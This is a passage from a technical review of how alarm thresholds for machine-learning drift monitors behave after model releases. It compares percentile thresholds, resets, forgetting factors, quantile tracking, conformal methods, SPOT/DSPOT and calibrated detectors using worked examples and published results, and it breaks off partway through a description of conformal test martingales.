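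After the release, the monitor is in alarm a fraction 1 − F₂(t) of the time, where t is the alarm threshold and F₂ is the cumulative distribution of the monitored values under the new model. This fraction is 5% only if the old and new cumulative distributions are equal at t, or if values from the old model make up a negligible share of the data used to set the threshold.

Suppose the signal exceeds x with probability $e^{-x}$ before the release, and the release doubles its scale, so that the probability becomes $e^{-x/2}$. The old threshold solves $e^{-t} = 0.05$, which gives t = 3.0. Immediately after the release, the signal exceeds this threshold with probability $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%. To follow the recovery, write u for the current alarm rate $e^{-t/2}$. The equation then becomes a quadratic:

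$$(1-w)\,u^2 + w\,u = 0.05$$

If the release halves the scale instead, the same steps give the last column below. The days assume a release on day 100.

| Days since the release | Share of new values, w | Time in alarm, scale doubled | Time in alarm, scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22% | 0.25% |
| 11 | 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.30% |
| 33 | 0.25 | 14.1% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 9.2% | 0.84% |
| 300 | 0.75 | 6.5% | 2.0% |
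| 900 | 0.9 | 5.5% | 3.5% |

When the signal's scale doubles, the monitor at first spends more than five hours a day in alarm. Singh warns that engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore the monitor or switch it off. When the scale halves, the monitor detects almost nothing, because an event has to push the signal twice as high as a fresh threshold would require, and the team gets no warning of this. The threshold also takes longer to recover than after a doubling. The highest 5% of the history comes almost entirely from before the change, when values were larger, so the old values keep the threshold too high until few of them remain in the history.

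If the values cluster more tightly around their average than in an exponential distribution, the same change in scale has a larger effect on the alarm rate. With the chi-square shape for ten bins, doubling the scale puts the monitor in alarm 49% of the time, and halving it reduces the time in alarm to about 0.01%.

The delay grows with the monitor's age. After a release on day 400, the new values take 400 days to make up half the history. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, derives a similar result for PITMonitor, which uses known outcomes to check whether a model's predicted probabilities have become less reliable. PITMonitor learns from a histogram of its past readings, with B bins and m readings from before a change. If the old pattern is misleading after the change, PITMonitor needs a number of new readings proportional to B + m before evidence begins to build up.

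In *Robust and Rapid Adaption for Concept Drift in Software System Anomaly Detection*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed anomalies at the search engine Sogou. They collected 288 series of minute-by-minute figures, such as page views per server, over six months. Operators had tuned seven kinds of detector to these series before lasting shifts in level. After upward shifts, a fixed cut-off flagged 52,678 normal minutes, about 61% of them, and its precision fell from 97% to 2%. After downward shifts, it missed all 2,004 anomalous minutes.

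A moving-average detector in the same study is more like SAMM. It compares each value with the average of the last 30 minutes, so its baseline catches up with a new level within that time. But its alarm band keeps the old width, and refilling the window did not solve the problem. After upward shifts, its precision dropped from 49% to 12%, and after downward shifts, the share of anomalous minutes it caught dropped from 83% to 19%.

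Limits calculated before a change can also hide it. In a handbook example from NIST, the US standards institute, repeated weighings of a kilogram standard shifted slightly after 1985. Only a few points crossed the control limits, and the shift was visible only in a plot of the measurements over time. NIST advises recalculating the limits from the data after 1985.

### When the noise changes for good

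A stale threshold does no harm if the signal returns to its old level after the spike, and the chi-square law suggests that the signal often should. In the version that Karasan and Hekimoğlu derive for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, sampling noise depends on the window sizes and the number of bins, but not on the share of observations in each bin. Even if a new model gives twice as many payments a high score, the sampling noise will be the same as before once both windows contain only the new model's scores.

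The average sampling noise is proportional to the number of occupied bins minus one. If the old model spread its scores over ten bins and the new one uses only five of them, the average noise falls by more than half.

Real fluctuations are the other exception, because the chi-square law leaves them out. A new model may respond more or less strongly than the old one to the daily and weekly changes in the payments. For example, suppose 10% of scores exceed 0.5 on average. With the old model, this share typically strays by 1 percentage point in a half-day window, and with the new model it strays by 2. The effect on the average signal depends on how much traffic there is. The calculation below uses ten bins and SAMM's window sizes for its smallest and largest datasets:

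| Dataset | Payments a day | Sampling noise alone | Average signal, old model | Average signal, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4,936 | 0.00053 | 0.00067 | 0.00104 |
| B2 | 40,301 | 0.00007 | 0.00020 | 0.00058 |

The same release raises the average signal by about 60% in A1 and almost triples it in B2. In a small stream, most of the signal is sampling noise, which stays the same across releases, while in a large stream most of it comes from real fluctuations, which each model responds to differently. A release was therefore most likely to leave a lasting change in B2. The signal may have become quieter because the new model responded less to the merchant's daily ups and downs, but Pinto and colleagues did not test this.

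Some releases may not cause a spike. *zScore-N* (2026) describes a service that rates the reputation of cryptocurrency wallets and compares the distribution of its scores with that of the previous release. Versions of the model trained from different random starting points agree to within a sixth of a point, and *zScore-N* concludes that routine retraining is safe. That conclusion goes too far, because this agreement only measures the randomness of training. A scheduled retraining also brings in new data, which may move the scores much more.

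### Contamination: the spike raises the threshold

The spike raises the alarm threshold even after the signal returns exactly to its old level, because the spike's values stay in the history used to compute the running percentile. Suppose the release comes on day 100 and the signal stays above all ordinary values for 3.5 days. When the spike ends, the history covers 103.5 days, and the highest 5% of it is 5.2 days. The spike takes up 3.5 of these, which leaves 1.7 days for the 100 ordinary ones. The nominal 95th percentile is now about the 98th percentile of ordinary values, so the monitor will be in alarm 1.7% of the time instead of 5%. By day 200, this figure has recovered only to 3.3%.

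An early release is worse because there is less history to outweigh the spike. If the release is on day 20, the spike makes up more than 5% of the history until day 70. Until then, the threshold lies among the spike's values, so ordinary fluctuations can't reach it.

The same thing happens permanently if releases come more often than every ten weeks, since 3.5 days is 5% of 70 days. With monthly releases, the monitor eventually raises alarms only on the most extreme day and a half of each spike. These figures are upper limits, because the signal is low at both ends of a spike. If only 2.5 days stand out, the interval is about seven weeks instead of ten.

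A Tukey fence, which uses the quartiles, would move much less. In their patent application, Sampaio and colleagues also mention pausing the percentile estimator whenever the signal is above the threshold. This keeps the spike out of the estimate, but it also discards the highest ordinary values, so the threshold can only fall. If the team starts pausing on day 100 and nothing else changes, the time in alarm rises from 5% to about 8% by day 200. After a release that makes the signal louder, pausing is harmful because it excludes the higher values that the estimate should now include. Pausing only for the 3.5 days after a known release avoids both problems.

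### Whether an alarm about a release is false

A release changes the model's scores but not the payments or the fraud, so it is not concept drift. The alarm is still correct in the statistical sense, because the scores in the two windows do differ. They differ because two different models produced them, which makes a release a clear case of the window effects that Gower-Winter and colleagues describe.

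The alarm's usefulness depends on what the team does with it. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a software update that permanently changed the processor load of a parking service. The load had stayed between 22% and 52%, but after the update it often dropped to zero or approached 100%. The monitoring system, which waits until three drift detectors agree, raised an alarm about ten minutes after the update. The alarm was correct and led to the right recommendation, which was to retrain the anomaly detector. But the engineers had deployed the update themselves, so a message from the deployment software could have started the retraining about ten minutes earlier.

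Suppressing all alarms after a release could hide unintended changes, as the experience at Sogou suggests. Ma and colleagues attribute 95% of the lasting shifts there to software changes, mostly the movement of traffic between servers. Sogou had more than 3,000 shifts a day, and operators expected over 80% of them. The rest included changes that nobody had intended, some caused by bugs or wrong settings. Their system, StepWise, therefore checks whether a software change caused the shift and then prompts an operator to confirm whether the shift was intended. If it wasn't, the operators undo the change.

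A fraud team can make this judgment easier by predicting the spike. Before the release, it can run both models on the same payments and calculate the distance between the two sets of scores. That distance is roughly how high the signal should go half a day after the release. If the peak is near the prediction, the team can count the alarm as false, because it reflects only the release. A peak three times as high suggests that something else has changed, such as the new model not receiving one of its inputs. An alarm rule for the days after a release could use the difference between the predicted and actual signal.

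### Resetting at each release

The obvious fix is to discard the old data and start again. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* recommends suspending decisions after a regime change and retraining on data from the new conditions. When the change is known in advance, it recommends scheduling both steps ahead of time. This creates *blind time*, during which the monitor cannot raise a reliable alarm.

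After SAMM's windows are emptied, it cannot detect drift for the 3.5 days they take to refill. That is tolerable once a year, but a team with monthly releases would have no drift detection 12% of the time. The team could restart after one day, with half a day of payments in each window. Sampling noise would then be 1.7 times its usual level, but the team could temporarily raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms. However, with such short windows, the monitor might compare payments made overnight with those made during the preceding day.

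Resetting the threshold takes much longer, because the monitor needs enough data to estimate how high the signal normally goes. With 100 bins, SPEAR sets its initial bin walls from the first 101 signal values. In B2 these arrive in less than four minutes and are almost identical, so the first threshold is meaningless. Pinto and colleagues calculate, for a different part of SAMM, that it takes about 60 independent values to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one from the top 5%. The data in the target window takes half a day to be fully replaced, so collecting 60 roughly independent signal values takes about 30 days. Even then, the threshold is so imprecise that the monitor could plausibly be in alarm anywhere from 2% to 14% of the time.

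Other fields have similar waiting times. SAS's *Short Run Process Control* notes that factories usually base their first control limits on 25 to 30 samples, but often cannot collect that many if they switch products frequently. *An anomaly detection method to reduce the effect of concept drift* (Jaiswal and Masuda, 2021) estimates that collecting new data after an abrupt change in a computer system takes days to weeks. It suggests that retraining may be unnecessary if the cause is a known event, such as a change in memory size.

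Refilling the windows and keeping the old threshold is therefore often better. Under the exponential assumption, the old threshold also keeps the time in alarm between 2% and 14% if the signal's scale ends up between about three quarters and one and a half times its former size. Within that range, a threshold set from a month of new data would be no improvement. The drop in B2, to a little under two thirds, falls just outside the range. A column in the trade magazine Quality Digest similarly advises factories that if a process moves to a new level and there is no reason to expect a change in its spread, they can get usable limits quickly by combining the new level with the old measure of spread.

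StepWise also keeps the old thresholds but rescales the incoming data to fit them. It pairs values from the same times of day before and after the shift, fits a straight line to the pairs, and uses the line to convert new values to the old scale. It refits the line as data arrive, for up to a day. For the fixed cut-off, rescaling reduced false alarms after upward shifts from 52,678 to 1,645 but raised missed anomalous minutes from 0 to 535. After downward shifts, missed minutes fell from 2,004 to 661, while false alarms rose from 0 to 2,519. The method works at Sogou because a straight line fitted the relationship well in all 282 expected shifts. A fraud model's scores rarely change linearly, so remapping them takes a more flexible transformation.

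A team that stores its payments can avoid most of the blind time. If it runs the new model on the last 3.5 days of payments before the release, both windows are full from the start. If it does the same for several months of payments, it can recompute the signal's history and set the threshold from that. In B2, 100 days would mean scoring about 4 million payments. The payments must be more recent than the new model's training data, because a model often gives more extreme scores to cases it has already seen. If the training data runs up to last month, the team has enough newer payments to fill the windows but not enough to set a good threshold. The team could also keep the old model running in the background and monitor its scores until the new model has built up its own history, but it would have to operate two models during that time.

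Banks may well release a new model because fraud has changed, so the monitor may be reset in the middle of an attack. If its windows refill while the attack continues, the fraudulent payments become part of the reference, and the signal stays low until the attack stops. A monitor that tracks the model's inputs, such as Feedzai's Feature Monitoring, can still detect the attack, because it can keep its reference period and thresholds through the release if the new model uses the same features.

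## Thresholds that follow recent data

Resetting a monitor works only if someone knows that the regime has changed. A team knows about its own releases, but may not hear about a merchant's new checkout page or a supplier's software update. An adaptive threshold gives recent signal values more influence than old ones, so it recovers even if nobody notices the change. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review, argues that such thresholds are necessary because fixed ones fail quickly on changing data. It adds that standardising the inputs does not prevent this, because the scores can still shift.

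### Forgetting old values

After seeing the release's effect in B2, Pinto and colleagues proposed an adaptive version of SPEAR, ideally with almost no settings, and named forgetting factors as one way to build it. A *forgetting factor* makes the weight of past signal values decay exponentially, with a half-life that the team chooses. Feature Monitoring does this with past payments. A sliding window is simpler because it keeps each value at full weight for a fixed time and then drops it.

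SPEAR would need little change to follow recent data. If its count of past values were capped at C, each new value would reduce the weight of the old ones by the same small fraction, giving them a half-life of about 0.69C values. For a half-life of 30 days in B2, C would be about 1.7 million. The outermost bin walls would also have to be able to move inwards. They currently move only outwards, so the top wall would stay at the height of an old spike.

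After one half-life, new values carry 50% of the weight; after two, they carry 75%, and so on. With these shares, the mixture formula from the previous section gives the recovery after a release that doubles or halves the signal's scale, for a target of 5%.

| Half-lives since the release | Weight of new values | Time in alarm, scale doubled | Time in alarm, scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22% | 0.25% |
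| 1 | 50% | 9.2% | 0.84% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

With a half-life of 30 days, the threshold reaches the fourth row of the table after about 90 days. A percentile of all past values would take 700 days to reach the same row if the release came on day 100. A 90-day sliding window recovers more slowly at first. After 30 days it leaves the monitor in alarm 12% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the 30-day half-life, but it recovers fully after 90 days.

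The faster a threshold forgets old data, the less precise it is. Exponential weights with a half-life of h days carry about as much information as an unweighted window of 2.9h days. With a half-life of 10 days, the window is about a month, so the threshold would always be as imprecise as one set a month after a reset, and the detector could be in alarm from 2% to 14% of the time. A half-life of 30 days narrows that range to roughly 2.5% to 9%.

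Forgetting also makes contamination worse at first. In a monitor that has run for a long time with a half-life of 30 days, the 3.5-day spike after a release holds 7.8% of the total weight when it ends. Because this is more than 5%, the threshold lies among the spike's values, and ordinary fluctuations cannot reach it for another 19 days. In an unweighted history of 100 days, the same spike would make up only 3.4%. Any half-life shorter than about 47 days causes this problem for a spike of this length. Pausing the estimate during the spike would solve it, but the team would again have to know when the release happened.

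### Moving the threshold after every check

*Online quantile tracking* needs no history of the signal. It stores only the current threshold q and a step size η. Let α be the target alarm rate, and let err be 1 if the signal exceeds the threshold at check t and 0 if it does not. The next threshold is

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha)$$

With a target of 5%, each check where the signal exceeds the threshold raises the threshold by 0.95η, and every other check lowers it by 0.05η. These movements cancel out when the signal exceeds the threshold at 5% of checks. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, derive the rule as gradient descent on the loss function used to estimate quantiles. They designed it for forecasts, where the threshold sets the width of a prediction interval and each update has to wait for the true outcome.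 A drift monitor can use the rule without labels, because it can compare the signal with the threshold immediately.

The threshold can rise 19 times as fast as it can fall. In the extreme case, it stays below the signal throughout a 3.5-day spike, so every check raises it, and it then takes at least 66 days to come back down, whatever the step size. After a lasting change, however, the rise can take longer than the fall. In the example with the exponential signal, the old threshold is 3.0. With a step of 0.3 and two checks a day, so that SAMM's target window is new each time, the tracker takes about 103 days on average to bring the alarm rate down to 6% if the scale doubles, but only about 72 days to bring it up to 4% if the scale halves. The fall is quicker because the threshold has less far to go, and because a rising threshold slows down as exceedances become rarer.

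*Adaptive conformal inference*, the method that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, adjusts the percentile instead of the threshold. The threshold is always the 1 − α_t quantile of recent values, and the level α_t follows the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

An alarm lowers α_t, which moves the threshold to a higher percentile. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is quantile tracking applied to the ranks of the values. Ranks have no units, so the same step size γ can work for signals of any scale. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use and a target of 5%, eleven alarms in a row push α_t below zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm at the next nine checks, even if the attack is still growing.

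Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices. A standard volatility model, refitted to the last 1,250 trading days, predicted each day's squared return, and the prediction interval was supposed to contain the true value on 90% of days. An interval based on a fixed percentile fell far short of this at times, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive interval stayed as close to 90% as chance would allow. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report good results for the adaptive method on all 12. However, they averaged how often the interval was right over two years. Missing every day for a month would lower that average by only about 4 percentage points, so it is a poor guide to how the method performs in the first weeks after a shock.

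### What the guarantee covers

Quantile tracking has a guarantee that assumes almost nothing about the data. Adding up all the steps from check 1 to check T gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha) = \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta}$$

The left side is the number of alarms in excess of the target, and the right side is the distance the threshold has moved, measured in steps. If the signal never exceeds some maximum b, the threshold cannot rise much above b, because no value would then exceed it. The excess is therefore never more than (b + η)/η alarms, and the alarm rate approaches α over time. This holds for any sequence of values, including one chosen by an attacker.

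The corresponding bound for adaptive conformal inference is loose. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.005, it allows up to 191 more alarms than the target rate implies. At two checks a day, the bound takes 26 years to guarantee an alarm rate within one percentage point of the target. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the worst case just after the start, and that actual performance is usually much better. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, a 2022 follow-up, acknowledges that much of the original paper's other theory requires a fixed reference distribution for the scores. It calls this assumption problematic because the distribution should be updated with the most recent data after a shift.

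According to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), the bound for quantile tracking applies to every stretch of checks, not just to the whole run, so a team could apply it to the month after a release. If the step is a tenth of the signal's maximum, there are at most 11 alarms above the target. In a month with 60 checks, the target is 3 alarms, so there could be up to 14, or 23% of checks. The old threshold in the example would have raised alarms on 22% of checks without any adaptation.

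The guarantee doesn't cover the timing of the alarms either. A program that raised an alarm at every twentieth check without using the data would satisfy it. The alarms are useful only if the threshold moves slowly enough for real events to exceed it.

This makes the step size the main decision. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the highest recent value. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a variant that scales the step to the difference between the highest and lowest recent values. Both rules work badly after a release. If the signal rarely exceeds 3 but has just peaked at 30, the step is about 3, and a single exceedance almost doubles the threshold. One way to avoid choosing a step size is to run several trackers and average them, giving more weight to those with the smallest recent losses. *Online conformal inference with retrospective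 adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes one such algorithm.

### Fitting the tail: SPOT and DSPOT

A team that wants very few false alarms needs a threshold far out in the tail, where past values are scarce. Among 1,000 past values, only one is expected above the 99.9th percentile. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses the theorem that, for most distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high level u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, which is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones.

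Their algorithm, SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), works as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 initial values and set u at their 98th percentile.
2. Fit σ and ξ to the values above u, called peaks.
3. Compute the alarm threshold z for the permitted exceedance probability r, where n is the number of values so far and N the number of peaks:

$$z = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{r\,n}{N}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right]$$

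4. If a new value exceeds z, raise an alarm and leave the value out of the model.
5. If it lies between u and z, add it to the peaks and repeat steps 2 and 3.
6. If it lies below u, only increase n by one.

For an exponential tail, the formula simplifies to u + σ ln(N/(rn)). With a scale σ of 1, u is 3.9, and 20 of the first 1,000 values lie above it. A permitted probability of 0.1% then gives a threshold of 3.9 + ln 20, or 6.9, which is correct for this distribution. The estimate uses 20 peaks rather than only the highest value.

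Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on two 15-minute recordings of internet traffic from consecutive days in August 2012. They monitored the share of SYN packets, which open connections and which attackers send in large numbers to find vulnerable machines. In this test, which contained no regime change, SPOT was calibrated on the end of the first recording and found 86% of the malicious traffic in the second, with a false-positive rate below 4%.

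Leaving out the alarms prevents short attacks from raising the threshold, but it also prevents SPOT from recovering after a large upward shift. If every new value exceeds z, SPOT discards them all, so the threshold never changes and the alarm never ends. A smaller shift that leaves many values below z changes the threshold slowly, because SPOT keeps all its past peaks. Thresholds far out in the tail are also more sensitive to a change of scale. If the scale of the exponential signal doubles, the exceedance rate of SPOT's threshold in the example rises 32-fold, from 0.1% to 3.2%, compared with 4.5-fold for a 95th-percentile threshold.

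DSPOT, the version for drifting data, subtracts a moving average of recent values before applying SPOT, so the threshold follows gradual changes in level. The moving average also leaves out values that set off an alarm, so a large jump stops DSPOT from updating, just as it does SPOT. This conflicts with Siffer and colleagues' statement that DSPOT reacts quickly to any change in the stream.

Siffer and colleagues found another weakness when they tested DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field. The peaks tended to point upwards in the first 8,000 minutes and downwards later. Because DSPOT keeps every peak, the upper threshold stayed too high for the rest of the recording. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

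### Recent uses of tail fitting

Tail fitting has become a standard choice. *FourStat* (2026), a detector for time series, lists it alongside fixed cut-offs and percentiles, and *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) applies it to floods of signalling messages in mobile networks. Siffer and colleagues wanted to remove the need for hand-set thresholds, but *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by a calibration factor. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses tail fitting to set the alarm threshold for a drift signal. It tests the threshold at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, but not at rates too low to estimate with an ordinary percentile, where tail fitting should help most.

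Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, tested an adaptive threshold on data from two European Space Agency missions. They retrained the anomaly detector every month, in effect releasing a new version each time, and refitted the tail of its scores. Each new threshold was 95% of the old threshold plus 5% of the new estimate, and it could change by at most 5% a month. The tail probability was 1%.

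| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly windows | 161 | 40 |
| Precision, by event | 85% | 72% |
| Recall, by event | 41% | 62% |
| Normal readings flagged | 2.3% | 19.9% |

The figure for Mission 2 in the last row is far above 1%. Alcarria and colleagues describe the 1% as a target for the tail, not a guaranteed false-alarm rate. They also merge detections less than six hours apart, which may add some normal readings to the total. Another likely cause is that the threshold hardly adapts. With these weights, it closes 5% of the gap to the fresh estimate each month, so it takes more than 13 months to close half the gap after an abrupt change. The 5% limit is almost redundant, because it matters only when the fresh estimate is more than twice the old threshold. Alcarria and colleagues do not report results for the same detectors with a fixed threshold, so we cannot tell from their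 experiment how much the adaptation contributed.

### Choosing the threshold by the model's accuracy

All these methods aim for a certain rate of alarms. Lu and colleagues instead ask whether responding to the alarms makes the model more accurate. Their algorithm, Dynamic Threshold Determination (DTD), works with an existing drift detector and processes the data in chunks. When the detector's signal exceeds the threshold, DTD runs three versions of the model in parallel for the next few chunks:

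- an early version, adapted to the chunk before the alarm
- a reactive version, adapted to the chunk that caused the alarm
- the previous model, without adaptation.

The most accurate version stays in use and determines the next threshold. If that is the early version, the alarm came too late, and DTD lowers the threshold to the signal's value one chunk earlier. If it is the reactive version, the threshold stays the same. If it is the previous model, DTD treats the alarm as false and raises the threshold to just above the signal's current value.

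The main example uses 58,000 flight records in 58 chunks, and the model has to predict delays. The HDDM-W detector, which follows a weighted average of the model's errors, raised 36 alarms with its published settings. With DTD it raised 3, and the average accuracy of a naive Bayes classifier rose from 48.64% to 58.31%. Other combinations gained less, and some lost accuracy:

| Data and classifier | Detector | Published threshold | With DTD |
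|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, naive Bayes | HDDM-W | 48.64% | 58.31% |
| Flights, neural network | HDDM-W | 60.55% | 64.59% |
| Flights, decision tree | HDDM-W | 61.11% | 61.55% |
| Flights, naive Bayes trained only after alarms | HDDM-A | 55.62% | 52.17% |
| Electricity prices, decision tree | DDM | 74.82% | 72.89% |

Lu and colleagues attribute such losses to luck, since one version may happen to do well in a short comparison. Most of the combinations they tested improved, but the large gain on the flight data may come from having fewer alarms, regardless of how the threshold was set. After each alarm, naive Bayes restarted from a single chunk of 1,000 flights with 679 features each. A detector that never raised an alarm would have avoided all 36 restarts. Lu and colleagues compare DTD with the detectors' published thresholds, but not with the best fixed threshold or with a model that never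 restarts.

They also offer a proof that changing thresholds outperform fixed ones. Their third theorem states that the best sequence of thresholds is at least as accurate as the best constant threshold. This follows directly from the definitions, because a constant threshold is a special case of a sequence that may change. The best sequence is also known only in hindsight, and the theorem doesn't show that DTD finds it. Their first theorem is more useful, because it shows that perfect detection can reduce accuracy, for example when a change lasts for a single case and the model adapts to it, then has to adapt back.

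DTD needs labels to compare the three models. In card fraud, the comparison would end weeks after the alarm, and the bank would have to keep all three models until then. Releases would cause another problem if a team applied DTD's rule to SAMM's signal. A release makes the signal spike even when nothing is wrong with the new model, so the version without adaptation would probably do best in the comparison, and DTD would set the threshold above the spike. Because the threshold changes only after an alarm, it would stay there unless a later event pushed the signal above it.

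### Slow attacks and gradual failures

The main objection to adaptive thresholds is that they also adapt to harmful changes. A fraud ring can increase its activity a little every week, and a data feed can deteriorate over months. If the threshold rises with the signal, the team never gets a clear alarm. SAMM's sliding reference window already hides slow change, but an adaptive threshold can hide it even when the signal is measured against a fixed reference window.

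For quantile tracking, the effect follows from the same sum that gives the guarantee. If the signal rises steadily by g per check, the threshold eventually rises at the same speed, and the alarm rate settles at

$$\alpha + \frac{g}{\eta}$$

Suppose a signal with the usual exponential fluctuations, measured against a fixed reference window, shifts upwards by 3 over a year. That is as far as the original threshold lay above zero. With two checks a day, the average alarm rates would be as follows:

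| Threshold | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker, step 0.3 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Tracker, step 0.01 | 18% | 36% |
| Fixed at 3.0 | 22% | 100% |

The tracker with the larger step produces about ten extra alarms over the year, fewer than one a month, which would probably go unnoticed. A sudden jump of the same size would also cause about ten extra alarms, but half of them would come in the first week. An attacker can therefore avoid attention by making the change gradually.

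SPOT has some protection because it leaves values above its alarm threshold, z, out of its model. However, it adds values between u and z to the model as peaks, so an attacker who keeps the signal in that range gradually raises the threshold.

One defense is to limit how fast the threshold can change, as Alcarria and colleagues do. A limit of 5% a month still lets the threshold rise by 80% in a year, so a slow enough attack gets through. The limit also slows the threshold's adjustment to harmless changes. If a release doubles the signal's scale, the threshold needs at least 14 months to catch up, and the team gets too many alarms in the meantime. A limit works best when legitimate changes are small and the team resets the threshold by hand after a large one.

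A team can also run a second, slower monitor next to the fast one. In the table, the tracker with a step of 0.01 signals a problem within six months, while the one with a step of 0.3 never does. Algorithms that run several step sizes at once already compute both thresholds, but they average them, which discards the warning. Keeping the thresholds separate and alerting the team when they diverge would take almost no extra computation. But the slow monitor also adapts, so it could miss an even slower change.

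Only a frozen reference rules this out. The team keeps data and a threshold from a period when the model is known to have worked, and neither changes automatically. The signal therefore includes all the change since that period, however gradual. Pinto and colleagues note that the experiments with the incremental Kolmogorov-Smirnov test used a fixed older window of this kind. As with any fixed reference window, the alarm stays on after a harmless release until someone replaces the reference.

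No rule that uses only the signal can avoid this choice, because a slow attack and a harmless change in customers' habits can produce the same series of values. A team can sensibly use an adaptive threshold for alarms that need a same-day response and a frozen reference for a monthly review. At the review, the team replaces the reference only if the model still performs well on cases whose outcomes are now known. Most fraud labels arrive in time for this review, though too late to stop an attack on the day it happens.

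## Thresholds set for a chosen false-alarm rate

A team can also decide first how many false alarms it will accept, then calculate the threshold from that number. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing at 0.05/30 brings the monthly chance back to about 5%, much as the Bonferroni correction does across features. But monitoring continues indefinitely, and after a year at that level the chance is 46%. To solve this problem, a team can either fix the average time to a false alarm or limit the chance that the monitor ever raises one.

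### A separate threshold for each step

Cobb and colleagues' detector lets the user choose μ, the expected number of cases until a false alarm. After every new case, the detector compares the latest W cases with a fixed reference window, and each check should have a 1/μ chance of a false alarm. They call such a detector memoryless because the chance of a false alarm doesn't depend on how long the detector has run without one.

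A single threshold can't achieve this, because successive windows overlap almost entirely. Cobb and colleagues therefore estimate each threshold from simulated runs that have passed all the earlier tests:

1. Draw 2W − 1 cases at random from the reference data and treat them as a short stream. The remaining cases form the reference window.
2. Slide a window of W cases along the stream and record its distance from the reference window at each of the W positions.
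3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Set the first threshold so that a share 1/μ of the runs exceeds it at the first position, and remove those runs.
5. Set the second threshold in the same way from the runs that are left, and continue through all W positions.
6. Keep the last threshold from then on.

The last step works because no case stays in the window for more than W tests. It is approximate, since cases that have left the window still have a slight indirect effect, but the experiments suggest the error is small.

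In the first experiment, the detectors used 1,000 synthetic reference cases and a window of 25. The chosen time to a false alarm ranged from 128 to 1,024 cases, and the table gives the average gap between the actual and chosen times.

| Detector | Distance | Gaussian data | Uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-statistic | MMD | 25% | 20% |
| LSDD-Inc | LSDD | 20% | 19% |
| Cobb and colleagues | MMD | 1.0% | 1.0% |
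| Cobb and colleagues | LSDD | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The B-statistic's error also varied in direction. On uniform data, its false alarms came about 30% later than intended with a target of 128 and about 30% earlier with a target of 1,024. The better calibration of Cobb and colleagues' MMD detector did not slow detection. When they set it to the B-statistic's actual false-alarm rate, it detected all four kinds of change in the test as quickly as the B-statistic did.

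The second experiment used tissue scans that a model classifies as benign or cancerous. Scans from three hospitals served as the reference, and the detector had to notice a switch to scans from a fourth hospital, where such models perform worse. A neural network first condensed each scan to 32 numbers. The detector used a window of 100 scans, and its threshold was set to give an average of 5,000 scans before a false alarm. The measured average was 4,949. After the switch to the fourth hospital, the detector raised an alarm within 52.8 scans on average.

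These results are averages over 100 or more separately configured detectors, but a team configures only one. In the hospital experiment, Cobb and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs per detector, so only about 20 runs exceeded each threshold. With so few runs above the threshold, a single detector's false-alarm rate could easily be a fifth higher or lower than intended.

The software company Seldon, where Cobb and colleagues worked, includes the detector in its open-source library Alibi Detect. The user supplies the reference data, the expected time to a false alarm and the window size. In *Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, Seldon recommends simulating at least ten runs for every case in the expected time. The default in Seldon's *mmd online* is 1,000 runs, which is enough for an expected time of 100 cases. If a user requests an expected time of 5,000 cases and keeps the default, the threshold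 can't be higher than the largest of 1,000 simulated distances. Unchanged data exceed that distance about once in 1,000 checks, so false alarms are roughly five times as frequent as requested. Seldon's version for single numbers, such as fraud scores, has a default of 10,000 runs, according to its *alibi_detect.cd.cvm_online module*.

### Betting that something has changed

A memoryless detector is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If its threshold is set for an average of 5,000 cases between false alarms, the chance of at least one in the first 5,000 cases is 63%. *Conformal test martingales* can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes such a martingale as the capital of a tester who starts with 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally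 likely. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable.

The method handles each new case as follows:

1. Give the case a strangeness score, such as its distance from the most similar earlier case.
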